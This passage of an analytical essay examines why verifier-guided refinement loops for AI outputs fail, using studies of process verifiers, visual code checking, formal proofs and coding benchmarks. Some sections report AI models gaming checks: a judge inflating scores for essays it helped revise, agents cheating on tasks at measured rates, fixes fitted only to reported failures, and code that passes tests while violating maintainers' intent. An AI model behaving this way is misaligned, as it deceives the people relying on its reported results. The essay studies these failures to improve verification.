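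Freivalds' test avoids the problem because it draws new random vectors for each check, which keeps q, the chance that a wrong answer passes, at one-half or below for every wrong answer. A language model's verdicts are also random, but q has no such limit. A wrong answer that passes 95% of calls has a 36% chance of passing 20 in a row.

### Errors that build up along an answer

When a verifier guides each step of a long answer, small errors can accumulate. Even if 99% of accepted steps are right, a 100-step answer is right only 37% of the time.

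In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study process verifiers, which estimate how promising a partial answer is. The generator chooses each next step with a probability that depends on this estimate. In one example, the generator writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and the string is valid if it contains no c. The verifier always rules out c but slightly overrates any partial string that ends in a.

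If it overrates them by 10%, the generator writes an a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. A string of 100 letters has about 52 a's instead of 50, which is well within chance variation. A string of 10,000 letters has about 5,240 instead of 5,000, which would almost never happen by chance. All the strings are valid, so the error affects only the mix of answers. That would matter to someone who wanted a representative sample, such as a set of inputs for testing a program.

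Their other example shows a loss of quality. The generator writes zeros and ones, and good guidance would make about 73% of them ones. The verifier's scores are accurate but arrive one step late, so the score for a new digit doesn't depend on that digit. The generator therefore chooses at random, and only half of the digits are ones. The late score does show whether the previous digit was a good choice, but only a generator that can erase its last step can use that information.

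The researchers' algorithm, VGB, generates an answer by taking a random walk among partial answers. At each point, it either adds a step or deletes the last one, with probabilities set by the generator and the verifier's scores. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, the inflated score makes the walk enter it too often but also back out of it more often. These effects cancel in the long run, so complete answers appear in the right proportions as long as their own scores are accurate. The researchers prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, the damage no longer grows with the length of the answer. VGB needs extra computation, however, because the walk backtracks.

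Backtracking can't repair a verifier that is wrong about finished answers. It removes only the errors that come from judging unfinished ones.

Another common method, beam search, keeps the highest-scoring partial answers at each step and drops the rest. Among partial answers of equal merit, the highest-scoring one is the one the verifier overrates most, so a wider search can find more of the verifier's mistakes. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, instead accept each proposed step at random, with a probability based on two scores, one for whether the step is correct and one for whether it is likely to lead to a right answer. After a rejection, the method proposes another step, up to five in all. It generates several answers this way and returns the most common one. Across five sets of reasoning problems, it was more accurate on average than beam search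 or voting alone.

### Stopping too soon

In a revision loop, a false acceptance ends work on an answer that another round might have repaired. Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, using TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams in code. A model was given 100 instructions, such as removing the teeth from a drawing of a shark. No test suite can check whether the new picture is right, so a second model scored it and wrote comments. The loop stopped when the picture got full marks or after five attempts. Eight people then rated the pictures, and only perfect ones counted as successes.

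The verifiers were much too lenient. When Qwen3-VL, a fairly small open model, checked its own drawings, only about 30% of those it gave full marks were perfect. When Gemini 3 Flash checked its own, the figure was about 70%.

The two generators benefited from different kinds of verifier. Qwen started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings. It reached 33 to 36 with detailed comments from Gemini, and 28 to 30 with only a score or a fixed message saying that the change had not been made. Gemini started with about 75, and comments helped it only slightly. The fixed message made its results worse, because Gemini kept changing drawings that were already right. Gemini improved most, to 85, with a verifier that gave no comments but compared each drawing with ones that people had already rated perfect, and so stopped the loop at the right time.

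That last verifier had something close to an answer key, so the result of 85 reflects how much accurate stopping can help rather than what a user could expect. The pattern also fits the calculation for a single round, in which a strong generator has more right answers to lose.

### Where a revising loop settles

Many revising loops change an answer a great deal in the first round or two and very little after that. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, describe this with a simple model. Let x* be the text on which the loop tends to settle, and d the distance of the current draft from x*. The model assumes that each round shrinks this distance by a factor ρ, which is below 1, and adds random variation of size σ:

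expected new d ≤ ρd + σ.

After t rounds, the expected distance is at most ρᵗd₀ + σ(1 − ρᵗ)/(1 − ρ), where d₀ is the starting distance. As t grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches σ/(1 − ρ), which more rounds can't lower. This recursion has the same form as the one for linear equations, with the model's random sampling in place of rounding errors.

The model also gives a stopping rule, under which refinement ends once the fading term is smaller than the floor. Wu and colleagues fitted the model to an abstract that an AI model repeatedly revised. The change in round t, measured as a distance between successive drafts, was about 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070. The fading term is 0.0092 in the second round and 0.0037 in the third, where it is below the floor of 0.0070, so most of the change from the third round on is random.

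When a program solves Ax = b, a residual of exactly zero identifies the true solution, so the loop moves toward the right answer. With a language model, though, x* is only the point where the loop settles. If the verifier consistently scores ornate prose higher, the loop will settle on ornate prose, and the drafts will stop changing just as they would if they were good. A steady answer is therefore a reason to stop, but not evidence that the answer is right.

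Wu and colleagues also assume the shrinking instead of proving it. They suggest testing it directly by starting the loop from several different drafts and checking whether the drafts grow more alike at the predicted rate.

### Optimising against the checker

The ceiling formula assumes that the generator draws its answers without regard to the verifier. A generator that sees the verifier's comments can change its mistakes into ones the verifier accepts, which raises a from round to round. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well. With p = 10% and b = 5%, a rise in a from 5% to 20% lowers the ceiling from 68% to 35%.

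Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, observed reward hacking without any training. They used GPT-3.5 as both judge and author to revise 23 college application essays over five rounds. The judge scored each version out of ten and wrote comments, and the author revised the essay. Human annotators scored the same versions with the same marking guide, and no annotator saw more than one version from the same sequence of revisions.

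The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. The human scores kept improving along with the judge's only on the grammar and punctuation part of the marking guide.

A second copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each version on its own, gave scores close to the human ones, so the model's leniency as a judge does not by itself explain the inflation. The inflation appeared when judge and author had seen the same earlier rounds, and it grew when they shared three rounds of history instead of one. When one had seen more rounds than the other, the gap between judge and humans was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the effect was milder and human ratings rose towards the end. The models are old and the set of essays is small, but the comparison between the two judges is a good reason to have a fresh copy make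 the final decision.

Current agents can also cheat more directly, for example by exploiting a loophole in a test. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the newest models, the rate ranges from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 62.8% for the worst model Gray Swan tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

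Even a low cheating rate matters in a loop that runs until something passes. Suppose an agent honestly solves a hard task in 2% of attempts and cheats in 0.8%, and the verifier passes both kinds and rejects everything else. Then 29% of the accepted solutions are cheats. If the agent cheats in 8% of attempts, 80% are. On an easy task that the agent honestly solves half the time, the same cheating rates make 2% and 14% of the accepted solutions cheats. These examples assume that the agent cheats equally often on hard and easy tasks. If agents cheat more when they are stuck, the results on hard tasks would be worse.

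### Keeping false acceptances down

A verifier that gives scores can use a stricter threshold, which lowers a and raises b. This helps only if the generator can redraw. Iyengar tested it on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, submitting only repairs that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the correct repairs that the verifier rejected. It was best to use no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

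Choosing the highest-scoring answer is the strictest selection rule, and it works only if the highest scores are reliable. In Iyengar's tests, choosing by the combined score from the Weaver project solved 86 to 93% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, it solved about 43%, less than using a single judge's verdict.

Limiting the number of draws helps because, as Stroebl and colleagues found, late acceptances come mostly from problems the generator can't solve. The loop then has to be able to return no answer. In the first table, a limit of ten draws leaves 54% of problems unanswered but avoids more than half of the wrong answers that 100 draws would produce. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and whether a person can take over the unanswered cases.

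Adding a different kind of check can do more than either. With p = 1% and a = b = 5%, one verifier gives a ceiling of 16%. If an answer must also pass a second verifier with the same error rates and independent errors, the ceiling rises to 78%. But if the second verifier accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepted, the ceiling is only 27%. A second check is therefore most useful if it relies on different evidence, such as running the program as well as reading it. Keeping one check out of the loop, so that the generator never receives its results, also prevents the generator from adapting to it.

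In Iyengar's tests, every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of the best possible choice in some setting. A method that used a small labelled sample to choose the number of draws, the models and the amount of checking came within 0.8 points of the best choice in every setting. The sample must come from the generator that will be used, because *a* depends on which generator's mistakes the verifier is judging.

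It is still unclear how much of the decline in long loops comes from hard problems being left after the easy ones are solved, and how much from generators adapting to the verifier. An experiment could separate the two by running the same generator and verifier on the same problems for perhaps 50 rounds, once with blind redrawing and once with feedback. It would label every answer with a check that neither loop uses, and record *a* for each problem in each round. With blind redrawing, *a* should stay constant on each problem. If it rises when the generator sees feedback, the generator is adapting to the verifier. Iyengar found no public collection with more than about 25 labelled attempts by one agent at each SWE-bench task, and estimates that 64 attempts per task would take about 32,000 runs.

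## Why refinement fails on hard and ill-conditioned problems

A problem can be hard for a refinement loop in three ways. A right answer may be hard to find, which makes the generator's accuracy, p, low. An answer may be hard to check, which makes the verifier's error rates high. Or the problem may be ill-conditioned, so that an answer with a small measured defect can still have a large error.

A problem can have any one of these properties without the others. Factorising the product of two huge primes is very hard, but anyone can check the result by multiplying. The claim that a large program has no security flaws fits in one sentence but may take months to check. Moler's eight equations are easy to solve and to check, yet half the digits of the first solution were wrong even though its residual was as small as rounding allows.

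### How far the comparison with ill-conditioning goes

Ill-conditioning is only an analogy when applied to AI outputs. For linear equations, the condition number κ limits how large the true error can be for a given residual. That limit depends on having a distance between answers and a linear way of correcting them, and most AI tasks have neither.

If a treaty dates from 1912, the answer 1913 may be as useless as 1750. One wrong character may stop a program from doing anything right, while a program that shares no line with a correct one may work perfectly. In a linear system, the solver can compute a correction and add it to the current solution, but revisions to answers and programs can interfere with each other. A programmer who fixes one failed test may break another, and two repairs that work separately may fail together.

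A small number of failed checks implies a small real error only if something bounds the error in terms of those failures. The condition number κ provides such a bound for linear equations, but most AI outputs have no equivalent.

### When the generator can't use a correct verdict

A true verdict doesn't help a generator that can't act on it. When Tao and colleagues correctly told models that their answers were wrong, for example, some of the models then chose the right option no more often than a random guess would. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, suggests that this problem gets worse as models improve, because stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Misreading a problem is a deep error because the model has to start again from a different understanding, whereas a second look can fix a slip in arithmetic.

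Li gave three older models 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and asked them to check and correct their wrong answers.

| | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at first | 66.4% | 70.4% | 94.0% |
| Wrong answers | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Share that were calculation errors | 62% | 37% | 22% |
| Fixed after one request | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
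| Fixed within three rounds of checking and re-solving | 67.9% | 60.8% | 20.0% |

DeepSeek reached its 20% in the first of the three rounds and fixed nothing after that, while the other two models kept improving through the third.

DeepSeek's results cover only 30 errors. It had fixed five of them after one request, and the 95% interval for its correction rate, 6 to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. The gap after three rounds is too large to be chance, but error depth is only one possible explanation. A strong model may be more consistent and repeat the same wrong answer. Some answer keys may also be wrong. If five of the 500 were, they could account for a sixth of DeepSeek's errors, which no revision could fix.

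Claude's results fit the hypothesis poorly. Only 37% of its errors were in calculation, yet it fixed 61% of all its errors. Even if it fixed every calculation error, it must also have fixed at least 38% of the supposedly deep ones. The error labels are doubtful, though, because each model classified its own mistakes. The models also had no confirmation that their answers were wrong, so the correction rates don't separate failure to notice an error from failure to repair it.

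Aguilar Martín's simulation experiments are a cleaner test because the generator received the exact cases that its program got wrong. When the missing rule was a one-dimensional barrier, such as a wall that stops a cart, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of the 111 attempts whose recordings included contact with the barrier. When the missing rule was a patch in a two-dimensional field, no attempt succeeded, even though the feedback was equally accurate.

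Some failed revisions fitted only the reported failures. In one, the model wrote a rule that stopped the cart if it was within 0.15 of the wall and moving slowly. The rule matched the recorded collisions, but it would not have stopped a fast cart.

Fixing this failure requires giving the generator a smaller task or help from a different corrector, not more rounds or a better verifier. When Aguilar Martín gave the model the shape and location of the patch and withheld one constant, the model inferred that constant in all 20 cases. Given only the shape, it never recovered the rest, although a three-line curve-fitting routine did so on 12 of the same 20 samples. A sensible split would be for the routine to find the location and the model to write the program around it.

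### A wall missing from the recordings

In the next kind of failure, a wrong answer passes the check. In one version, which Aguilar Martín calls an omitted mode, the program leaves out a rule of the real system that seldom shows up in the sampled data.

The generator received recordings of 40 random runs and a description of the cart that left out the wall. It wrote a simulator and revised it until it reproduced every recorded step. A planning program then used the simulator to choose the cart's movements.

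By the formula given earlier, N random runs all miss the wall with probability (1 − r)^N, where r is the share of runs that touch it. With the wall at one position, r was 1.14%, and

(1 − 0.0114)^40 ≈ 0.63.

In such cases the recordings contain no trace of the wall, so a simulator without one reproduces them perfectly. Of 40 independent sets of recordings, 20 included no contact with the wall. The formula predicts 25, and the difference is within the range of chance. All 20 sets led to an accepted simulator with no wall.

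Testing the finished simulator on 40 fresh runs lowers the chance that an omitted wall goes unnoticed only from 63% to 40%, since the omission now goes unnoticed only if none of the 80 runs reveals it. Lowering that chance to 1% would take about 400 runs in total.

Greater precision, the traditional remedy in numerical analysis, doesn't help. The simulator is exactly right everywhere except at the wall, so the verifier needs runs that reach the wall, and comparing the same runs more strictly reveals nothing new. Aguilar Martín varied the permitted error from 10⁻⁹ to 0.3, and the chance of exposing the missing wall stayed the same.

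An error can hide this well only because the wall acts abruptly. Suppose the real system and the simulator are both smooth, in the sense that neither one's output changes by more than L for each unit of change in its input. Their difference then changes by at most 2L per unit. If they disagree by η at one point, they still disagree by at least η − 2Ld at a distance d from it, so the disagreement exceeds a tolerance ε everywhere within a distance of

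(η − ε)/(2L).

With η = 4.2, ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the radius is about 1, and random runs are more likely to enter a region of that size than to hit a single point. But a wall stops the cart instantly, so no finite L applies there and the error can be confined to the moment of contact. Such abrupt changes are common in computer code, since any "if" statement can introduce one.

The omitted wall is also the closest example here to a measured case of ill-conditioning. About 1% of random runs exposed the fault, but a planner that relied on the faulty simulator scored 0.02 on average, against 17.77 with a correct simulator. The faulty simulator wrongly predicted a large reward beyond the wall, so the planner, which was searching for high rewards, went where the random runs seldom had. A second planning method, whose search seldom reached that far, scored almost as well with the same kind of fault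 as it did with a correct simulator. Unlike κ, which depends only on the equations, the damage here depended on which planner used the simulator's predictions and how.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a companion study of games, derives the same formula for rules that random play rarely triggers. According to Aguilar Martín, models in that study persistently failed to learn such a rule even when the examples showed it.

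### Proofs of the wrong theorem

Exact checkers have this problem when the specification is wrong. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote Lean versions of the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. The work took ten months, and the team reviewed every statement by hand. Audits by two AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50. In another seven, the published theorem itself was false as written, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 formal statements by October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections.

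Some mistakes come from the conventions of the language. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A statement can therefore look right to a mathematician and mean something else. Their software found 398 flaws that it could prove mechanically, in 13 versions of five collections of problems. (Some versions overlap, so this isn't a count of separate mistakes.)

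A mistake in a formal statement can make it too easy or impossible to prove. Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 statements that were unprovable because of mistakes, and neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

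Formal statements that are accidentally easier than the problems they are meant to express matter more as those problems get harder. Suppose 10 of 100 formal statements have this flaw, and a prover proves nine of them. If it also proves half of the 90 faithful statements, 17% of its accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem. If the faithful statements are so hard that it proves only one, 90% of its accepted proofs are of the wrong theorem.

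The remedy is to test the statement before searching for a proof. Browning and colleagues asked their AI auditors to try special cases and to look for unexpectedly simple proofs or disproofs, since either would suggest a mistake. Nobody found another mistake in the first six weeks or so after the corrected statements came out.

### Code that passes its tests

Software tests have the same weakness, and asking a project's maintainers whether they would accept the code can measure it. In the study mentioned at the start, METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written code changes. METR didn't tell them which changes came from a person.

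The maintainers' judgement was noisy. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted, so METR measured the AI changes against that rate rather than 100%. Even so, only about half of the AI changes that passed the tests met the standard. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem. The agents had one attempt and no reviewer comments, so the result doesn't show what they could achieve with better feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

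Tests can also require more than the task describes. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark METR used, choosing tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of those audited. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour the task never mentioned. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

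METR, by contrast, had maintainers review rejected changes for 27 tasks and found a valid change for only one task. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. When a loop gets stuck on the last few tasks of a benchmark, the cause may therefore be a test that no reasonable answer can pass. A model may still pass such a test by remembering the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them the model's reasoning drew on the software's later release notes.

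FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure what maintainers want. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with these written standards.

One task was to add a function that would print all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The screen looked the same, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the model's code.

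In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks in the FrontierCode benchmark, 13.4%. In October Cognition released a new version of the benchmark (*FrontierCode 2.0*, 2026). The following month Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the new version, the best result in the company's comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The scores come from different versions of the benchmark, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

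Written standards bring back some of the problems of fallible verifiers, because a language model grades style. To limit these problems, each task's author has to check for false acceptances by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution, and then for false rejections by writing a valid solution unlike the intended one. Anyone who writes tests for a refinement loop could do the same.

### When harder problems weaken the verifier

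Sometimes the specification is fine but the verifier applies it badly. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how such errors depend on the problem, the generator and the verifier. They tested 15 models as both generators and verifiers on more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They counted a question as hard if the models seldom solved it.

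On harder questions, the verifiers rejected a larger share of right answers (the false rejection rate b). The share of wrong answers they accepted (the false acceptance rate a) showed no clear trend.

The verifiers in the study tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. If a verifier's own solution was wrong, it rejected correct answers that disagreed with it. On hard mathematics problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake of this kind. For a verifier that works this way, a problem that is hard to solve is also hard to check, even if a quicker check exists. The study's design partly builds in this link between solving and checking, though, because the models that served as verifiers also determined which questions counted as hard.

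The generator's strength mainly affected how often the verifier accepted wrong solutions. The drop in caught errors mentioned at the start, from 68% to 17%, comes from this study. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made other obvious mistakes. Strong models were more likely to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their solutions looked sound.

A stronger verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where verifiers that were better at solving problems were steadily better at checking them. On hard mathematics questions, the average of the rates at which verifiers accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. On hard reasoning questions, the verifiers did worse than random guessing. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similarly small gains on the hardest questions. These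 models date from 2024 and 2025, and different questions would no doubt be hard for newer ones.

Most of the damage to a redrawing loop may still come from the generator. Suppose the false acceptance rate a stays at 30%, while the generator's accuracy p falls from 80% on easy questions to 5% on hard ones and the false rejection rate b rises from 5% to 40%. By the ceiling formula from the previous section, the accuracy of accepted answers falls from 93% to 10%. If b had stayed at 5%, that accuracy would still have fallen to 14%. The extra false rejections would do more harm in a revising loop, which may change the few right answers it has into wrong ones.

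Zhou and colleagues' explanation suggests giving the verifier smaller pieces to check. Suppose a verifier reworks a ten-step solution, has a 10% chance of a slip at each step, and rejects the answer if it makes any slip. It then rejects 65% of correct solutions, and the generator has to redo all ten steps each time. If the verifier checks one step at a time, it rejects 10% of correct steps, and the generator redoes only the rejected step. Step checks don't by themselves reduce false acceptances, so they work best where each step has an exact test.

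### Hard theorems with exact checkers

However, refinement has succeeded on some of the hardest problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose Lean proof passed several independent checkers. It has also succeeded on many less famous theorems. On August 17, 2026, Browning and colleagues released statements of 50 theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* without formal proofs, and by October 2 AI systems had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40. One system, Axiom Prover, had proved all 40.

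These successes show that refinement can work even when answers are hard to find. They fit the narrower explanations, because formal mathematics avoids two of the failures and limits the third. Lean's false acceptance rate doesn't rise with the difficulty of the theorem. Long proofs split into lemmas, so the generator can work on a small problem with an exact error message. The specification can still be wrong, as it was in 11 of the 50, but it is usually short enough for experts to check line by line. A proof also has no equivalent of a small residual, since Lean rejects proofs that are only nearly right.

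The *Annals* theorems already had published proofs, so the provers mostly had to translate and complete known arguments, and some may have had access to the papers. People may also have helped, and the teams didn't have the same limits on attempts or computing power. Ten statements remained unproved in October. Several theorems in the set depend on the classification of finite simple groups. Its proof runs to more than ten thousand pages, which nobody had formalised by then, and an exact checker doesn't shorten that work.

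### An experiment to separate the causes

In most published results, a failed loop could have failed for any of these reasons. Researchers could separate them by changing one part of the loop at a time on the same set of coding tasks, from easy to hard:

- The verdicts come either from a language model or from experts who apply the same written specification without error.
- The specification is either the original one or a version that the project's maintainers have corrected.
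- The corrector is either the model that wrote the code or a different one that is known to be better at repairs.

That gives eight combinations, and the researchers would need to test all of them, because a perfect verdict may look useless until it is paired with a better corrector. Maintainers would decide whether to accept each program without knowing which combination produced it. With 100 tasks, they would review 800 programs, a little under three times the number of AI changes in METR's study.

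If expert verdicts alone closed most of the gap between easy and hard tasks, the main cause would be a weak verifier. If programs kept passing until the maintainers corrected the specification, the specification would be at fault. If neither change helped without the new corrector, that would mean the original model couldn't use the feedback. A ninth condition that redraws answers without feedback, using the same amount of computation, would show how much of any gain came from extra attempts.

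Researchers should measure difficulty with models that take no other part in the experiment, which would avoid the built-in link in Zhou and colleagues' study. They could also test the error depth hypothesis by having people classify the errors before any revision begins, without knowing which model made each one.
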